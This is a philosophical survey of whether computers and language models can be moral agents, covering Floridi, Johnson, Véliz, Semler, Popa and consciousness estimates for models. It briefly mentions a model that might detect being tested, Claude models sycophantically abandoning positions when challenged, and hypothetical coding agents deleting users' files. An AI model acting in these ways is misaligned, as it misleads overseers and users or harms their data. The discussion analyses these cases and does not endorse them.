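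The argument depends on Floridi's definitions of a moral action as one that can cause moral good or evil, and of a moral agent as anything capable of such an action. The machine qualifies under these definitions, with no need for the camera. If we reject them, the camera proves little because it can't show what H and W intended. In that sense the choice of level does decide the answer in advance, unless there is an independent reason for leaving intentions out.

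Floridi argues that we should judge by what we can observe, because nobody has guaranteed access to another's mental states. But people infer intentions from what they observe all the time. A court deciding whether a nurse killed a patient deliberately will look at what the nurse knew, said and stood to gain.

Floridi and Sanders define good and evil conduct by a threshold on the observables. An agent is good if all its actions respect the threshold, and evil if any action violates it. For a spam filter, the observable might be the share of messages it misplaces, and its users might agree to tolerate 2 percent. A filter that misplaces 12 messages in 1,000 is then good, and one that misplaces 30 is evil. The calculation here is trivial, and people make the moral judgement when they choose 2 percent as the threshold.

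This is a sensible way to test a filter, but it is less clear why the result should count as a moral judgment of the filter, since a knife can also be too blunt for its purpose. Floridi and Sanders could answer that a knife doesn't adapt. But adaptability was supposed to make the filter an agent, and something more seems necessary to make its failures moral wrongs rather than technical faults.

The theory's most valuable part is its distinction between being the source of an action and being responsible for it. Floridi calls the source "accountable" and reserves "responsible" for agents with the right intentional states, whom we can praise or blame. He gives two examples of agents who are accountable but not responsible. A search-and-rescue dog saves a life but thinks it is playing a game. Oedipus kills his father and marries his mother after doing his best to avoid both.

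The examples show that someone can do a thing without deserving blame for it, but not that something without a mind can do it. The dog wants to find the person. Oedipus meant to strike the man he met on the road but didn't know who the man was, so his case is like the householder's with the burglar. Without the dog's wants and Oedipus's intentions, it is doubtful that either did anything. Floridi's remaining example, a company, acts through people who have intentions. Philosophers are still arguing over this "mindless morality". Aboumohammadi Ardakan and Zakeri (2026) weigh it against the standard account of moral agency in *A Study and Evaluation of the Mindless Morality Theory*. Some critics go further and hold that a moral agent must be conscious.

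Floridi expects the theory to have practical benefits. If an artificial agent behaves badly and nobody can say which person is to blame, people can deal with the agent directly by repairing, disconnecting or deleting it, much as antivirus software does with an infected file. But engineers can repair a machine without calling it an agent, and deleting the Therac-25's software would not have compensated anybody. According to the encyclopedia entry, many people involved in such accidents could have acted differently. Several people are therefore partly to blame, which makes a court's task harder but is no reason to blame the software too.

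### Johnson's missing condition

Johnson starts from the account of action that most moral philosophers accept. On her summary, behaviour counts as action, and is open to moral judgement, if it meets five conditions:

1. The agent has an internal state made up of beliefs, desires and other mental states, one of which is an "intending to act".
2. The agent does something outwardly, such as moving its body.
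3. The internal state causes the outward event.
4. The outward event has an effect.
5. The effect falls on a patient, meaning someone or something that can be harmed or helped.

She grants that computers meet the last four without much difficulty. A computer's internal states cause it to send a signal, the signal can switch off a life-support machine, and the person attached to the machine can die. It is also not hard to tell which states are internal, since we draw that line for computers roughly as we do for people.

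In Johnson's view, computers fail the first condition because they have no mental states. Even if we decided to call some of their states mental, she argues, none would be an intending to act, because that arises from freedom. In her example, John and Jack have the same beliefs and desires about Mary, and each sees a gun within reach, but only John shoots her. Only John formed an intending to act, a difference Johnson traces to their freedom. She admits that this is somewhat mysterious, but thinks that morality makes sense only because human behaviour has this non-deterministic side.

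The standard theory of action requires less than Johnson does, since it doesn't specify whether anything caused the agent's intention. If determinism is true, so that the past and the laws of nature fix everything that happens, John could not have done otherwise, and he fails Johnson's first condition along with the computer. Johnson would presumably accept this and say that there would be no morality in such a world either. Her argument then depends on the claim that people could have done otherwise, which philosophers have disputed for centuries.

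Many philosophers, known as compatibilists, think that people can be free even if determinism is true, because acting freely means acting from one's own reasons and without compulsion. On this view John can still act freely, but Johnson loses her reason for excluding a computer, because it would no longer matter that a machine's states determine what it does. One could still exclude the machine for having no reasons of its own, but that repeats her first point, about mental states, and is not a separate objection about freedom.

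Insisting that human choices are undetermined doesn't help either, because some computers' choices are undetermined too, at least in the sense that chance affects them. Two copies of a language model can receive the same text and, because the software draws tokens at random, one may delete a file while the other leaves it alone. As with John and Jack, nothing in their prior states explains the difference. Nobody would say that this unexplained difference makes the copy that deleted the file free, so it is hard to see why one should make John free.

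Johnson anticipates part of this. She says that some computers may be non-deterministic but are not free in the way humans are, then corrects herself and says that perhaps we have no way of knowing whether the two kinds of non-determinism are alike. The correction is reasonable, but it doesn't support her conclusion that computers can never be moral agents, because if we can't know whether the two kinds are alike, we can't rule out that computers could be moral agents.

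Floridi makes the opposite mistake and sets the standard for freedom too low. In his view, artificial agents are already free because they are non-deterministic and could have acted differently had they chosen differently. This shows that they are free only if they make choices. He infers that they do from the three criteria, but Menace also meets those criteria at the tournament level.

Powers (2013), in *On the Moral Agency of Computers*, shows how much the answer to whether computers can be moral agents depends on the freedom requirement. He and Johnson had worked out the account of action that she used, and he builds on the same tradition, but he concludes that computers could become moral agents. In his version, an agent acts for its own reasons, which consist of its own intentional states. If those states cause it to harm or help someone, it is a moral agent. He doesn't require consciousness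 or any further freedom.

Powers answers the objection that nobody will ever find a reason inside a computer by saying that nobody will find one in a brain either. A scan that explained a man's odd behaviour by his brain states would not give his reasons for it, because reasons belong to a different kind of explanation. This is a fair reply to anyone who expects to see a belief in the circuitry. Powers is less convincing when he says he can think of no evidence that a computer's states are not meaningful to it, since the same is true of a calculator. He needs positive evidence that some machines have reasons of their own, and he mostly leaves that to future technology.

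### Designer, artifact and user

Johnson also disagrees with people who think computers have nothing to do with morality, and she calls computers moral entities. Designers make an artifact to respond to certain inputs in certain ways, and she describes this readiness as a kind of intentionality that they put into it. A stick also responds predictably when pushed, but nobody made it for a purpose. The artifact's intentionality stays latent until a user supplies an input. Johnson says the designer, the artifact and the user then act as one.

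Her simplest case is a landmine that kills a child many years after a war. No one else is nearby, and the mine must explode once the child steps on it. Neither the soldiers who buried it nor its designers meant to kill that child, but their intentions explain why the mine was in the field and why it exploded under pressure. Treating the explosion like a rockfall would therefore leave out what matters most about it.

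Johnson then considers a program that searches the internet for vulnerable computers and infects them with a worm. The program learns as it runs, and eventually neither its designer nor its user knows exactly how it works. Johnson says that this changes nothing, because the program "learns as it was programmed to learn". The designer and user took a risk by releasing something they didn't fully understand, and they share in whatever it does. The argument therefore also applies to language models, whose makers release them knowing that nobody can foresee most of what they will do.

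Johnson is persuasive on responsibility. Technology and Society's *Recommendations for Future Development of Artificial Agents* makes a similar case about the "responsibility gap", a term for harms caused by machines for which no person seems fairly to blame. It argues that any such gap will result from people's decisions to deploy technology without knowing how it will behave, not from the technology's complexity. But blaming people for taking that risk does not rule out that the machine itself acts. A firm that hires a driver it knows to be reckless is to blame for the crash, even though the driver was the one driving.

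To rule out machines that act, Johnson also has to claim that future computer systems will remain the products of human behaviour, institutions and decisions "no matter how independently" they behave. This is one of the few premises in the dispute that no improvement in machines can overturn. People are also products of other people's behaviour, through their upbringing, as Turing's reply to Lovelace implied.

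A defender can reply that parents don't design their children. The encyclopedia entry reports that Hakli and Mäkelä take this line, arguing that engineering and programming undermine the autonomy that moral agency requires. Gudmunsen (2025), in *Designing responsible agents*, describes their argument as an analogy with people whom someone else has manipulated, and disputes it on the basis of the mainstream theories of responsibility. An imaginary case suggests that he is right to. Suppose a clinic assembled an embryo gene by gene so that the child would grow up to be curious and kind. As an adult she would still act when she helped a neighbour. Johnson could explain this by saying that the woman has intendings to act and a computer does not. Then the first condition is what excludes the computer, and the fact that people made it plays no part. (Whether a machine's goals can be its own if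 people gave them to it is a narrower question, and a later argument against AI agency rests on it.)

Johnson also has a practical reason for resisting the phrase "artificial moral agent". She thinks it disconnects what computers do from the people who build and deploy them, and encourages the belief that technology develops by a logic of its own that nobody can change. Johnson and Miller (2008), in *Un-making artificial moral agents*, credit Floridi and Sanders with drawing attention to the moral status of computers that perform tasks for people. Powers summarises both Johnson's own paper and *Un-making artificial moral agents* as rejecting the "untethering" of computers from their designers and from the social conditions in which people make and use them.

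Johnson says that any level of abstraction that separates a machine's behaviour from the people who design and use it is irrelevant to whether the machine is a moral agent. The levels she allows always include those people, so a computer could hardly turn out to act alone. She therefore needs an independent reason for her choice of level as much as Floridi does. Her warning about lost responsibility is a reason to consider those people when assigning blame, but it would apply equally if the machine were an agent too.

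Others have looked for a middle position. Brey (2014) proposes calling artifacts "moral factors" in networks of people and things, rather than moral agents. He allows that future robots may be able to deliberate about moral questions but expects them to lack other important features of human agents. According to the encyclopedia entry, Peter-Paul Verbeek attributes agency to the user, the designer and the artifact, and holds that the artifact's share can't be separated from the people's or reduced to it. Verbeek therefore accepts Johnson's three parties but also credits the artifact with agency, which suggests that identifying the three parties doesn't by itself settle which of them are agents.

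### Agency as a relation

Floridi and Johnson disagree about which systems are agents, but both look for a property that a system has or lacks. In *Agents without Agency*, a paper from the 2025 AAAI/ACM conference on AI, ethics and society, Timaite and Castelle reject this approach. Drawing on sociology and linguistic anthropology, they argue that agency is a status people attribute to one another and sometimes to things, and that it can vary with the observer and the setting. On this view, it makes no sense to say that AI models have "increasing agency" or to score their agency.

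Timaite and Castelle take from the anthropologists Enfield and Kockelman the idea that agency has two sides, flexibility and accountability. Flexibility covers controlling one's behaviour, designing it for a purpose, and foreseeing how others will react. Accountability means that others can praise or blame what one does and ask for reasons, and that one has rights and duties regarding it. Timaite and Castelle then check six definitions of an agent from the 1990s against this scheme. All six include control and design. Only one, by Cristiano Castelfranchi, includes any accountability, which is an expectation that agents return favours. The "weak" and "strong" notions of Wooldridge and Jennings include none.

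Floridi uses "accountable" to mean being the source of a good or bad outcome, which requires nothing from anyone else, whereas Timaite and Castelle use it to mean having to answer to others. Unlike Menace, a language model can produce reasons for what it did whenever someone asks, but those reasons may have little to do with what caused the act. The model also has nothing to lose if its answer is unsatisfactory.

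As evidence that agency lies in the attribution, Timaite and Castelle cite a study in which some people who had talked to a chatbot came to regard it as an agent and others did not. This disagreement doesn't show that there is no right answer, any more than disagreement over whether lobsters feel pain does. A study of attributions can show when people treat a system as an agent, but Floridi and Johnson disagree about whether people should.

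The view is also hard to reconcile with Timaite and Castelle's warning that companies have an incentive to persuade the public that their models are agents, since blame would then fall on an opaque neural network and not on the firm. The worry is a good one. But if agency were only a matter of attribution, a company that persuaded everybody would have made its model an agent. Its critics could no longer say that people were mistaken, only that the attribution was unwise because it lets the firm escape blame. This may be enough for Timaite and Castelle, who want their account to help regulators license such systems. A licence could settle who must answer for what a system does, but it would not settle for Johnson or Powers whether the system itself did it, because both think that this depends on what happens inside the machine.

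## The argument that moral agency needs conscious experience, 2009 to 2026

Many philosophers who deny that computers can be moral agents give a simpler reason than Johnson's, which is that computers feel nothing. The argument runs:

1. Only something with phenomenal consciousness can be a moral agent.
2. Language models have no phenomenal consciousness.
3. Therefore language models are not moral agents.

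The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject a premise. No improvement in machines could affect the first premise, which is about morality, but the second is about particular machines and might be true of one model and false of its successor. Some defenders set a higher standard by requiring sentience, the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad.

Even if the argument is sound, it covers only moral agency. The philosopher Kenneth Einar Himma, who published a detailed version in 2009, grants that dogs act even though they cannot deliberate about reasons. A language model might be an agent in the same limited way. If a coding agent deletes a customer's files, the argument implies that we shouldn't hold the software responsible, but it doesn't settle whether the software deleted them or only the people who ran it did.

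The most prominent recent statement of the argument is the Vatican's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026), issued on 25 May, which concerns the human person in the time of artificial intelligence. The neuroscientist Erik Hoel quotes its central passage on machines in The Intrinsic Perspective's *Don't dethrone consciousness!* Leo writes that AI systems "do not undergo experiences", feel neither joy nor pain, and do not know from within what love or responsibility means. He adds that they have no moral conscience and do not understand what they produce, because they lack the "affective, relational and spiritual perspective" through which people grow in wisdom. Leo therefore requires more than experience. A machine that felt pain might still have no spiritual life, so he could accept that the second premise had become false and keep his conclusion.

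At the encyclical's presentation, Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah said that his team, which studies what happens inside language models, finds states that "functionally mirror joy, satisfaction, fear, grief, and unease". He added that he did not know what this meant. Defenders of the first premise would say that a state that functions like fear but that nobody feels is not enough for moral agency.

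### Deliberation, blame and the right reasons

On Himma's account, a moral agent must be able to choose its acts freely and to know right from wrong. If somebody injects you with a drug that makes you helplessly angry, you don't freely choose what you do next. To know right from wrong, you need concepts such as "wrong" and "permissible", and a grasp of basic principles, such as the one against harming people who have done nothing to warrant it. You also have to notice when the facts make a principle relevant, and apply it correctly in clear cases. Himma admits that none of these conditions mentions consciousness, but he thinks that each presupposes it.

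One of his reasons is that moral deliberation seems to require consciousness, according to the summary in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency* (Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore, 2025). This is plausible if "consciousness" means access consciousness, since nobody can weigh information that is unavailable for reasoning. But the first premise also requires that there be something it is like to do the weighing, and the need to deliberate doesn't establish that.

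Himma's other reason is that praise and punishment are rational responses only to beings that can feel such things as pride and shame. He requires only the capacity for these feelings, so a woman who drowns while saving a child still deserves praise she will never feel, because she was capable of feeling it while she lived.

Madva (2019), in *Equal Rights for Zombies?*, develops this idea using P. F. Strawson's 1962 essay "Freedom and Resentment". Strawson explained responsibility through "reactive attitudes", such as resentment and gratitude, which people have toward one another's good or ill will. Madva argues that these attitudes are partly feelings, so something that feels nothing could not really resent an insult, and it would be absurd to resent something that could never be hurt by blame. Such a thing could neither hold others responsible nor be held responsible itself.

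Madva was answering Neil Levy, who had argued for the opposite conclusion in 2014. Levy used the philosophers' zombie, an imaginary being that functions exactly as a person does but has no experience. He argued that a zombie can do everything we can, including deliberate and control itself, and that what we can do is enough to make us responsible. A zombie could therefore be responsible too, so responsibility doesn't require phenomenal consciousness. Madva replied that this assumes what Levy needs to prove, because if forgiving someone involves feeling a certain way, a zombie can't do everything we can.

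Madva's reply blocks Levy's argument but, as Madva acknowledges, doesn't prove the first premise. Both sides eventually rely on contested intuitions. Strawson, for example, doesn't give readers who find it sensible to blame a zombie an explanation of why it isn't.

Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser asked in 2015 whether a machine could act for the right reasons. Someone who returns a lost wallet only for the reward has done the right thing but earns little moral credit. According to Semler's *Moral Agency without Consciousness* (2025), they argued that no set of rules can capture morality, so nobody can program moral deliberation into a robot. They also mentioned "phenomenal quality" as a plausible requirement of moral judgment, but did not say that consciousness was necessary. Jenkins and Purves went further in a 2017 paper with Brian Talbot, arguing that robots cannot act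 for reasons because they lack consciousness.

As Semler points out, the difficulty about rules concerns how people program machines, not consciousness. It also applies poorly to language models, because nobody gives such a model a complete list of moral rules. The model learns its moral vocabulary from examples, much of it from text in which people argue about what to do. The idea that moral credit requires acting for the right reasons doesn't depend on how people build machines, but it still needs an argument that a reason must be felt to be the right one.

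### Véliz's moral zombies

Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, argues that moral agency requires sentience. A moral zombie would act exactly as a human moral agent does. It might give to charity, keep its promises or betray its friends, but it would feel no pleasure in giving and no guilt about the betrayal. We can imagine such a creature, so the power to do good and harm doesn't depend on sentience. Hurricanes, for example, do harm without feeling anything. But Véliz concludes that the idea of a moral zombie being a moral agent is incoherent. She calls algorithms "functional" moral zombies because they replace people in some decisions with moral consequences, such as whom to hire or jail, without feeling anything.

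Véliz examines autonomy and responsibility, two capacities that philosophers have thought essential to moral agency. For autonomy, Véliz works through the philosopher Nomy Arpaly's list of eight meanings of the word.

| Sense of autonomy | What Véliz says about it |
|---|---|
| Getting by without other people's help | Irrelevant, because a tornado does too |
| Thinking independently of others | Irrelevant, because a chess computer does so in a sense |
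| Having a right to decide how to live | Presupposes moral agency, so cannot test for it |
| Being true to one's convictions | Someone who only imitates others is still a moral agent |
| Identifying with one's desires and acts | A calm person who screams at a partner, out of character, is still a moral agent |
| Living up to an ideal, such as Nietzsche's free spirit | Most competent adults would fail |
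| Governing oneself by values one can reflect on | Relevant, and algorithms cannot do it |
| Responding to reasons | Relevant, and algorithms cannot do it |

The first row rules out the autonomy that Floridi and Sanders attributed to programs in their "mind-less morality". The last two rows matter most. Véliz imagines a robot that sees someone struggling with heavy shopping and offers to carry it. Véliz says that for the robot, the person's aching arms are only part of an instruction, not a reason to help. The robot has no desires and no idea what aching arms feel like.

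For-profit colleges in the United States use algorithms to find potential students among people in the poorest postal codes who have clicked on advertisements for payday loans. The algorithms do not question whether it is right to prey on these people, or decide to look for more ethical work. Véliz thinks that an algorithm, unlike a person, cannot be persuaded with good reasons and can only be programmed.

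Véliz then argues that both failures have the same cause. To recognise another's claim not to be hurt, we need some sense of what hurting is. Someone who has never given birth can sympathise with a woman in labour, but a being that had never felt any pain or pleasure would have no experience to draw on. When we consider an act, we imagine its effects on others and flinch or smile at the thought, and these feelings motivate us. An AI that feels nothing could at most hold a list of "values" with a number for the importance of each. Véliz calls this position Humean, after David Hume, who held that beliefs move us to act morally only when joined by some passion.

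This conflates knowing what pain is like with caring about it, both of which experience is supposed to provide. A torturer knows what pain is like and uses that knowledge to inflict it. Véliz comes close to this point when discussing psychopaths, who are sentient and often intelligent but, in Véliz's view, not full moral agents. Véliz concludes that sentience is necessary but not sufficient, because moral agency may also require emotions such as guilt and compassion, which depend on sentience. That is consistent, but it makes the example of the aching arms less important, since a being could know the feeling and not care. Véliz has to show that nothing could care without feeling, but the remark that "entities that do not feel cannot value" is more an assertion of this than an argument for it.

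Véliz also answers people who think that behaving like a moral agent is enough to be one, arguing partly that an algorithm would follow only stand-ins for moral reasons. A programmer who wanted to prevent suffering might tell a machine not to make people cry, but would then have to add an exception for vaccinating children, and could never foresee every exception needed. Like the point about rules in Purves, Jenkins and Strawser, this is a fair criticism of a program built from rules, but language models are not built that way. Véliz's more important worry is practical, and Johnson shared it: if we call algorithms moral agents, the people responsible for the harm may escape blame. That worry could be justified even if the machines were moral agents.

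Véliz answers the suggestion that algorithms merely lack intelligence by arguing that a chess program with moral objections to chess could at least shut itself down in protest. Chatbots now refuse requests they classify as harmful, but Véliz could say that these refusals are not protests because the chatbots' makers trained them to refuse.

### Moral agency without experience

Semler argues against the first premise by imagining that we are helping to build a robot meant to be a moral agent, and that we can give it any capacity except consciousness. Semler then asks, for each capacity that moral agency is supposed to require, whether we could provide it without consciousness.

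The robot has to be able to act, which on the standard theory requires beliefs, desires and intentions. Most of these have no particular feel. A person can believe for years that Switzerland is a country without the belief feeling like anything, and it can still lead them to pack a passport. A teacher who wants a whiteboard marker need not feel a craving for one. Semler adds that the usual modern "Humean" account defines a desire by its role in combining with beliefs to produce action. Véliz, however, appeals to Hume for nearly the opposite conclusion.

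These examples are convincing about single states in people who are otherwise conscious. Searle thought that a state is about something only if it is potentially conscious. He would say that a belief about Switzerland qualifies because its owner could bring it to mind, while nothing in the robot could come to mind that way. Semler's argument therefore depends on theories of belief that Searle rejected, though these include most of the popular ones.

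The robot also needs moral concepts. Equality and democracy raise no special problem, and one can know what sandpaper is without ever having touched it. Pain is harder because a robot would lack part of the concept, namely what pain feels like. Semler grants this but argues that nobody has the whole of any concept, and that when somebody else is hurt, we apply a concept of pain that doesn't consist in feeling it. The robot could know that people in pain want the pain to stop, that causing pain is bad, and how pain changes what people do. That would be enough for it to know its obligations.

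Raffaele Rodogno objects that this is like a blind person's grasp of "red". With a device that reads light frequencies, a blind person could draw most of the right conclusions about red things, but could not understand how colours affect people's moods, because that depends on how the colours look. Semler replies that blind people can learn that blue is calming, and even why. It would be odd to say that they lacked the concept altogether.

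Responding to moral reasons has three parts, and Semler argues that none of them needs conscious experience. If the quickest way home would injure a bystander, a moral agent has to notice the bystander, treat the injury as a reason against that route, and change its route for that reason. It should also be sensitive to other facts. If it is dividing money between two people and learns that one has robbed the other, it should change the division. Véliz holds that an agent must "feel" the pull of a reason to follow it. Semler answers that people usually follow reasons this way, but that other ways are possible. People also make decent decisions when they feel little, or when fear and self-interest give them motives to do otherwise.

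Semler has the most difficulty with moral understanding. Semler adopts Alison Hills's definition, on which understanding why something is wrong consists of abilities such as following an explanation, giving one in your own words, and working out what to say about a similar case. None of these seems to require conscious experience. The obvious objection is that a being which has never felt anything would only be reciting moral claims without understanding them. Semler replies that we constantly understand the importance of things we haven't been through. A person who has never been a refugee can see why being one matters, and most of us think it is wrong to hurt an octopus even though we have no idea what it is like to be one.

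The difficulty is that everyone in these examples has felt something, so we may well understand an octopus's suffering by starting from our own, even if the two are very different. Semler acknowledges this, and admits that the claim is partly speculative because no known being has moral understanding without consciousness. The conclusion is therefore modest. Defenders of the first premise now have to explain why a small amount of felt pain would turn knowledge that pain is bad into real understanding, when a great deal of other knowledge would not. Nobody in this debate has explained this well, so the premise remains unproved, though it has not been shown to be false.

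A last objection is that without feelings the robot would have no motive to do right. Semler thinks this would be persuasive only if people always acted in order to feel a certain way, which most philosophers deny. Kantians even hold that moral motives should not depend on feeling. A robot could desire that others be well off, and it might have fewer competing selfish desires, since it would get no pleasure from satisfying them. This reply works if a desire is any state that produces action in the right way, but if desire has to involve being drawn to something, as Véliz believes, the robot's state would not be a desire.

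Some of the first premise's appeal may come from a different idea, that we should sometimes prefer a conscious decision-maker even if unfeeling machines were real moral agents. Semler (2025) argues for this idea in *Moral Agents Unlike Us*. Some roles involve relationships or kinds of responsibility for which it matters that the decision-maker can feel and can be wronged. One might therefore object to a robot judge in a criminal court without denying that it was a moral agent.

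Formosa and colleagues also take seriously the possibility of a limited kind of moral agency without consciousness. An ordinary toaster's warning light comes on because its designers wanted to prevent burns, but they imagine a toaster that turns on its light because it has deliberated and concluded that it ought to warn people. Even that toaster could do too little to count as a moral agent. But a system that could identify the moral considerations in a wide range of new situations, weigh them and decide accordingly might be a limited moral agent, even without any experience. They stress that they are exploring this idea and not defending it. They also think that only a conscious being can be wronged, so if the idea is right, there could be moral agents that nobody can wrong.

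They are much more skeptical of existing machines, which they say lack even the agency of a bacterium. Current systems, they write, operate within pre-programmed objectives, do not learn from experience as they go, and cannot revise the values that training gave them. None of these reasons concerns consciousness. They compare such systems to people whose values come from an oppressive upbringing. The comparison is a little awkward for their case, because those people are still agents, and usually moral ones.

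*Artificial Persons* (Howells-Whitaker and Lazar, 2026) makes the bolder claim that a machine without sentience could be a person. It uses the political philosopher John Rawls's account of a person as anyone with two "moral powers". One is a sense of justice, the ability to understand fair terms of cooperation, apply them and act from them. The other is the ability to form, revise and pursue a view of what would make one's own life worthwhile.

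The hardest part is acting "from" justice, since an unfeeling machine might seem able only to act in accordance with it. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar reply that Rawls was concerned with reliability, and wanted to exclude citizens who keep to fair terms while they are weak but abandon them once they have a majority. A machine that kept to the terms in both situations would satisfy him. Engineers could test this by simulating both, though a clever system might realise it was being tested. Reliability is a reasonable reading of what a stable society needs from its members, but it doesn't show that the machine would deserve moral credit for its fairness, which is what Purves and his colleagues were asking about.

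Their example of the second power is an artist who is devoted to the work and indifferent to personal happiness, and whose view of a good life does not include feelings. But the artist can feel, so this example, like Semler's, shows only that a sentient being can have aims beyond feeling good.

Howells-Whitaker and Lazar don't think any current system is a person. They think a language model alone probably never will be, and that the harnesses now surrounding such models don't add enough. A person has to keep its commitments over a long time, and they doubt that something that exists for a few minutes could be one. They expect machines to acquire the two powers only if people design them to. Semler also says genuine artificial moral agents are a long way off. These critics reject the first premise, but they still have other reasons for denying that language models are moral agents.

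### Can anyone persuade a language model?

When Véliz wrote that we can programme an algorithm but not persuade it, the typical algorithm took in a job application and returned a score. There was no way even to offer it a reason. A user can offer one to a language model. Suppose a model is drafting a letter about a colleague's absence and mentions her diagnosis. The user objects that the colleague told only her manager. The model takes the diagnosis out, and leaves out another colleague's when it drafts the next letter. Nobody has altered the program or the weights. In the everyday sense of the words, the user gave the model a reason and it changed what it wrote.

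There is also some evidence that models can handle unfamiliar moral reasons. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar report that the best models can identify what matters morally in new cases, and that these models' judgments vary less with the wording of a case than those of typical human subjects. They also cite a 2025 study by Kilov and colleagues, in which models' moral reasoning was rated at least as good as people's when the relevant facts were obvious, but worse when they were not.

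However, a model can change course just because someone disagreed, without responding to their reasons. Hoel quotes a professor's description of an earlier Claude as a graduate student called Claudia. When a member of her committee objects to her planned experiment, she apologises profusely and proposes another. When somebody objects to that one, she apologises again and returns to the first, without mentioning what was wrong with it. In The Intrinsic Perspective, Hoel says that Claude Opus 4.8 still behaves like this.

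Semler's requirement that decisions vary with the reasons suggests a better test. An experimenter could give a model a good reason stated timidly and a bad one stated firmly, and see which had more effect. A model that followed the good reason across many subjects would be responding to reasons. Neither the Claudia story nor the findings on moral reasoning show how current models would do. Even a good result would not show whether the reason a model gave for changing its mind was the one that changed it.

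Véliz could accept a good result and still deny that anyone had persuaded the model. She could argue that training it to take account of objections is just a roundabout way of programming it, but Turing's reply to Lovelace applies here too, since people also learn from others to listen to reasons. A better argument for her is that a reason, in her sense, has to matter to whoever acts on it, and nothing matters to a being that can't feel. On that reading, no behaviour could count as being persuaded. But then the claim about persuasion doesn't independently support the view that moral agency needs sentience, because one has to accept that view first.

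The letter example gives no grounds for disputing Véliz's claim that no reason could convince an algorithm to give up the goal people set for it. The model changed the wording because of what the user told it, but it kept trying to help the user write letters, as its makers had trained it to do.

### Whether language models are conscious

Writers often treat the second premise as too obvious to need defending. Véliz says that nobody can prove an algorithm feels nothing, but that the same is true of rocks, so the burden of proof falls on those who think algorithms do feel. This argument was reasonable in 2021 and may still be, but researchers have since tried to weigh the evidence more carefully.

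*Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (Shiller, Duffy and colleagues, January 2026) is the most systematic attempt to assess whether language models are conscious. Experts disagree about what consciousness is, so the model includes 13 views of it. Some are scientific theories, such as the global workspace theory, on which a state is conscious when its content is broadcast widely within the system. Others are informal, such as the view that anything that seems like a person when you talk to it is probably conscious. Under each view, some features matter more than others, and 206 more specific indicators provide evidence about those features. Experts estimated how likely it was that language models from 2024, such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, had each indicator.

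The calculation starts with a one in six probability that a system is conscious, the same for every system, and then adjusts it using the indicators. The median result for the language models, averaged over the 13 views, was 8 percent. The same method gave humans 85 percent, chickens a little under 50 percent, and ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, 0.6 percent.

Shiller and colleagues warn against concluding that the language models had an 8 percent chance of being conscious, because the starting figure of one in six was largely arbitrary. They do tentatively endorse the direction and strength of the change. One in six is odds of 1 to 5, or 0.2, and 8 percent is odds of about 0.087, so the evidence multiplied the odds by about 0.43. By the same rough arithmetic, someone who started at even odds would have ended at about 30 percent. The evidence on ELIZA multiplied the odds by 0.05.

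The results also differed between views. The evidence favoured consciousness on four of them, and the view that looks for complex internal processing gave 57 percent. The view that looks for similarity to living organisms gave 2 percent. A newer model might score higher on the processing view but no higher on the organism view, since it would still not be alive. The results therefore support the second premise for the models of 2024, though not strongly, and they are less informative about the systems of late 2026. They also concern consciousness in general, whereas Véliz requires the capacity for pleasure and pain, which a conscious machine could lack.

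Hoel thinks this kind of exercise tells us little, because nearly all the theories were designed for human brains and give silly results elsewhere. He says the global workspace theory, if applied to the United States, would probably imply that the whole country is conscious. In The Intrinsic Perspective he argues instead that no testable and informative theory could imply that today's language models are conscious.

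His argument starts from a mathematical result, that a network with a single hidden layer can approximate any function from inputs to outputs. In principle, then, one could remove a language model's layers one at a time, adjusting the rest so that its answers stayed the same. The final model would be close to a giant table of questions and answers, with almost nothing inside it for a theory of consciousness to describe. If a theory implied that consciousness had disappeared along the way, no experiment on the model's behaviour could confirm this, because the behaviour would not have changed. If it implied instead that consciousness had survived, then consciousness would depend only on the answers, and there would be no point in looking inside the model.

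Hoel limits the argument to models whose weights no longer change, and thinks that it may not apply to brains and that other kinds of AI might be conscious. Even for models with fixed weights, it doesn't quite establish the second premise. If it works, it shows that science could never have good grounds for calling such a model conscious. It doesn't show that the model isn't conscious, unless we assume that every conscious system can be identified by some testable theory. For someone deciding whether to blame the model, however, the practical result may be much the same, because nobody could ever show that it felt the blame.

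## The argument that an AI system's goals belong to people, 2021 to 2026

Even a conscious machine might pursue only goals that somebody else had set for it. In *Human Goals are Constitutive of Agency in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2021), the philosopher Elena Popa argues that AI systems can act, but the goals they act on belong to the people who research, design and approve them, so only people can be morally responsible for the results. Her argument resembles Lovelace's objection but is narrower, because Popa allows that a machine can do things nobody told it to do.

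### Popa's ladder of goals

Popa starts with autonomy because engineers often make it a condition of agency without defining it consistently. Sometimes they call a system autonomous if it works without human intervention, which could include a chatbot that picks from a short list of prepared replies. At other times they mean that it acts to achieve goals, or even sets goals, in a particular environment. Popa thinks the question of agency arises only for systems that are autonomous in this more demanding sense. She then asks whose goals they are, a question the engineering literature usually leaves open.

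Popa's main example is an app that monitors its user's mental health. The app learns to treat some of what the user tells it as warning signs, without being given a complete list, and responds with a plan, such as suggesting a helpline. If the signs are ambiguous, it may overestimate the risk of self-harm. No designer decided that this particular user should see a helpline number. But Popa argues that the app errs on the side of caution because its designers wanted people to seek help, and that its workings alone can't explain that caution.

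The app's goals therefore form a ladder. It looks for warning signs so that it can suggest a helpline at the right time, it suggests the helpline so that the user will seek help, and it wants the user to seek help for the sake of the user's mental health. The app may work out the lower rungs for itself, but the top one came from its designers. Popa thinks this holds generally, and that any goals an AI system sets itself are sub-goals of the ones people built into it. In outline, the argument runs:

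1. An AI system's highest goals come from the people who design and deploy it.
2. Any goals it sets for itself are sub-goals of those.
3. So the goals it pursues belong to people and not to the system.
4. Only an agent that sets and pursues its own goals can be morally responsible.
5. So AI systems are not morally responsible.

The third step is the most questionable, because it moves from where a goal came from to whose goal it is. Popa supports it by comparing machines with animals. An animal never chose to want to survive and reproduce, and may be unable to represent either goal, but both are its own as a matter of biology. Scientists might design artificial organisms that can reproduce because this uses fewer resources than building each generation from scratch. These organisms might behave just like animals, but on Popa's view their offspring would exist to serve the research project.

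Domestic animals complicate the comparison. Shepherds bred collies to herd, so a collie's urge to round up sheep exists to serve a human project, as an AI system's goals do, yet the urge seems to be the collie's own. Popa could answer that a collie also wants food and warmth, which no shepherd gave it, while an AI system has no wants more basic than the goals people set. That is a good answer, but it gives up the idea that a goal can't be an agent's own if people put it there.

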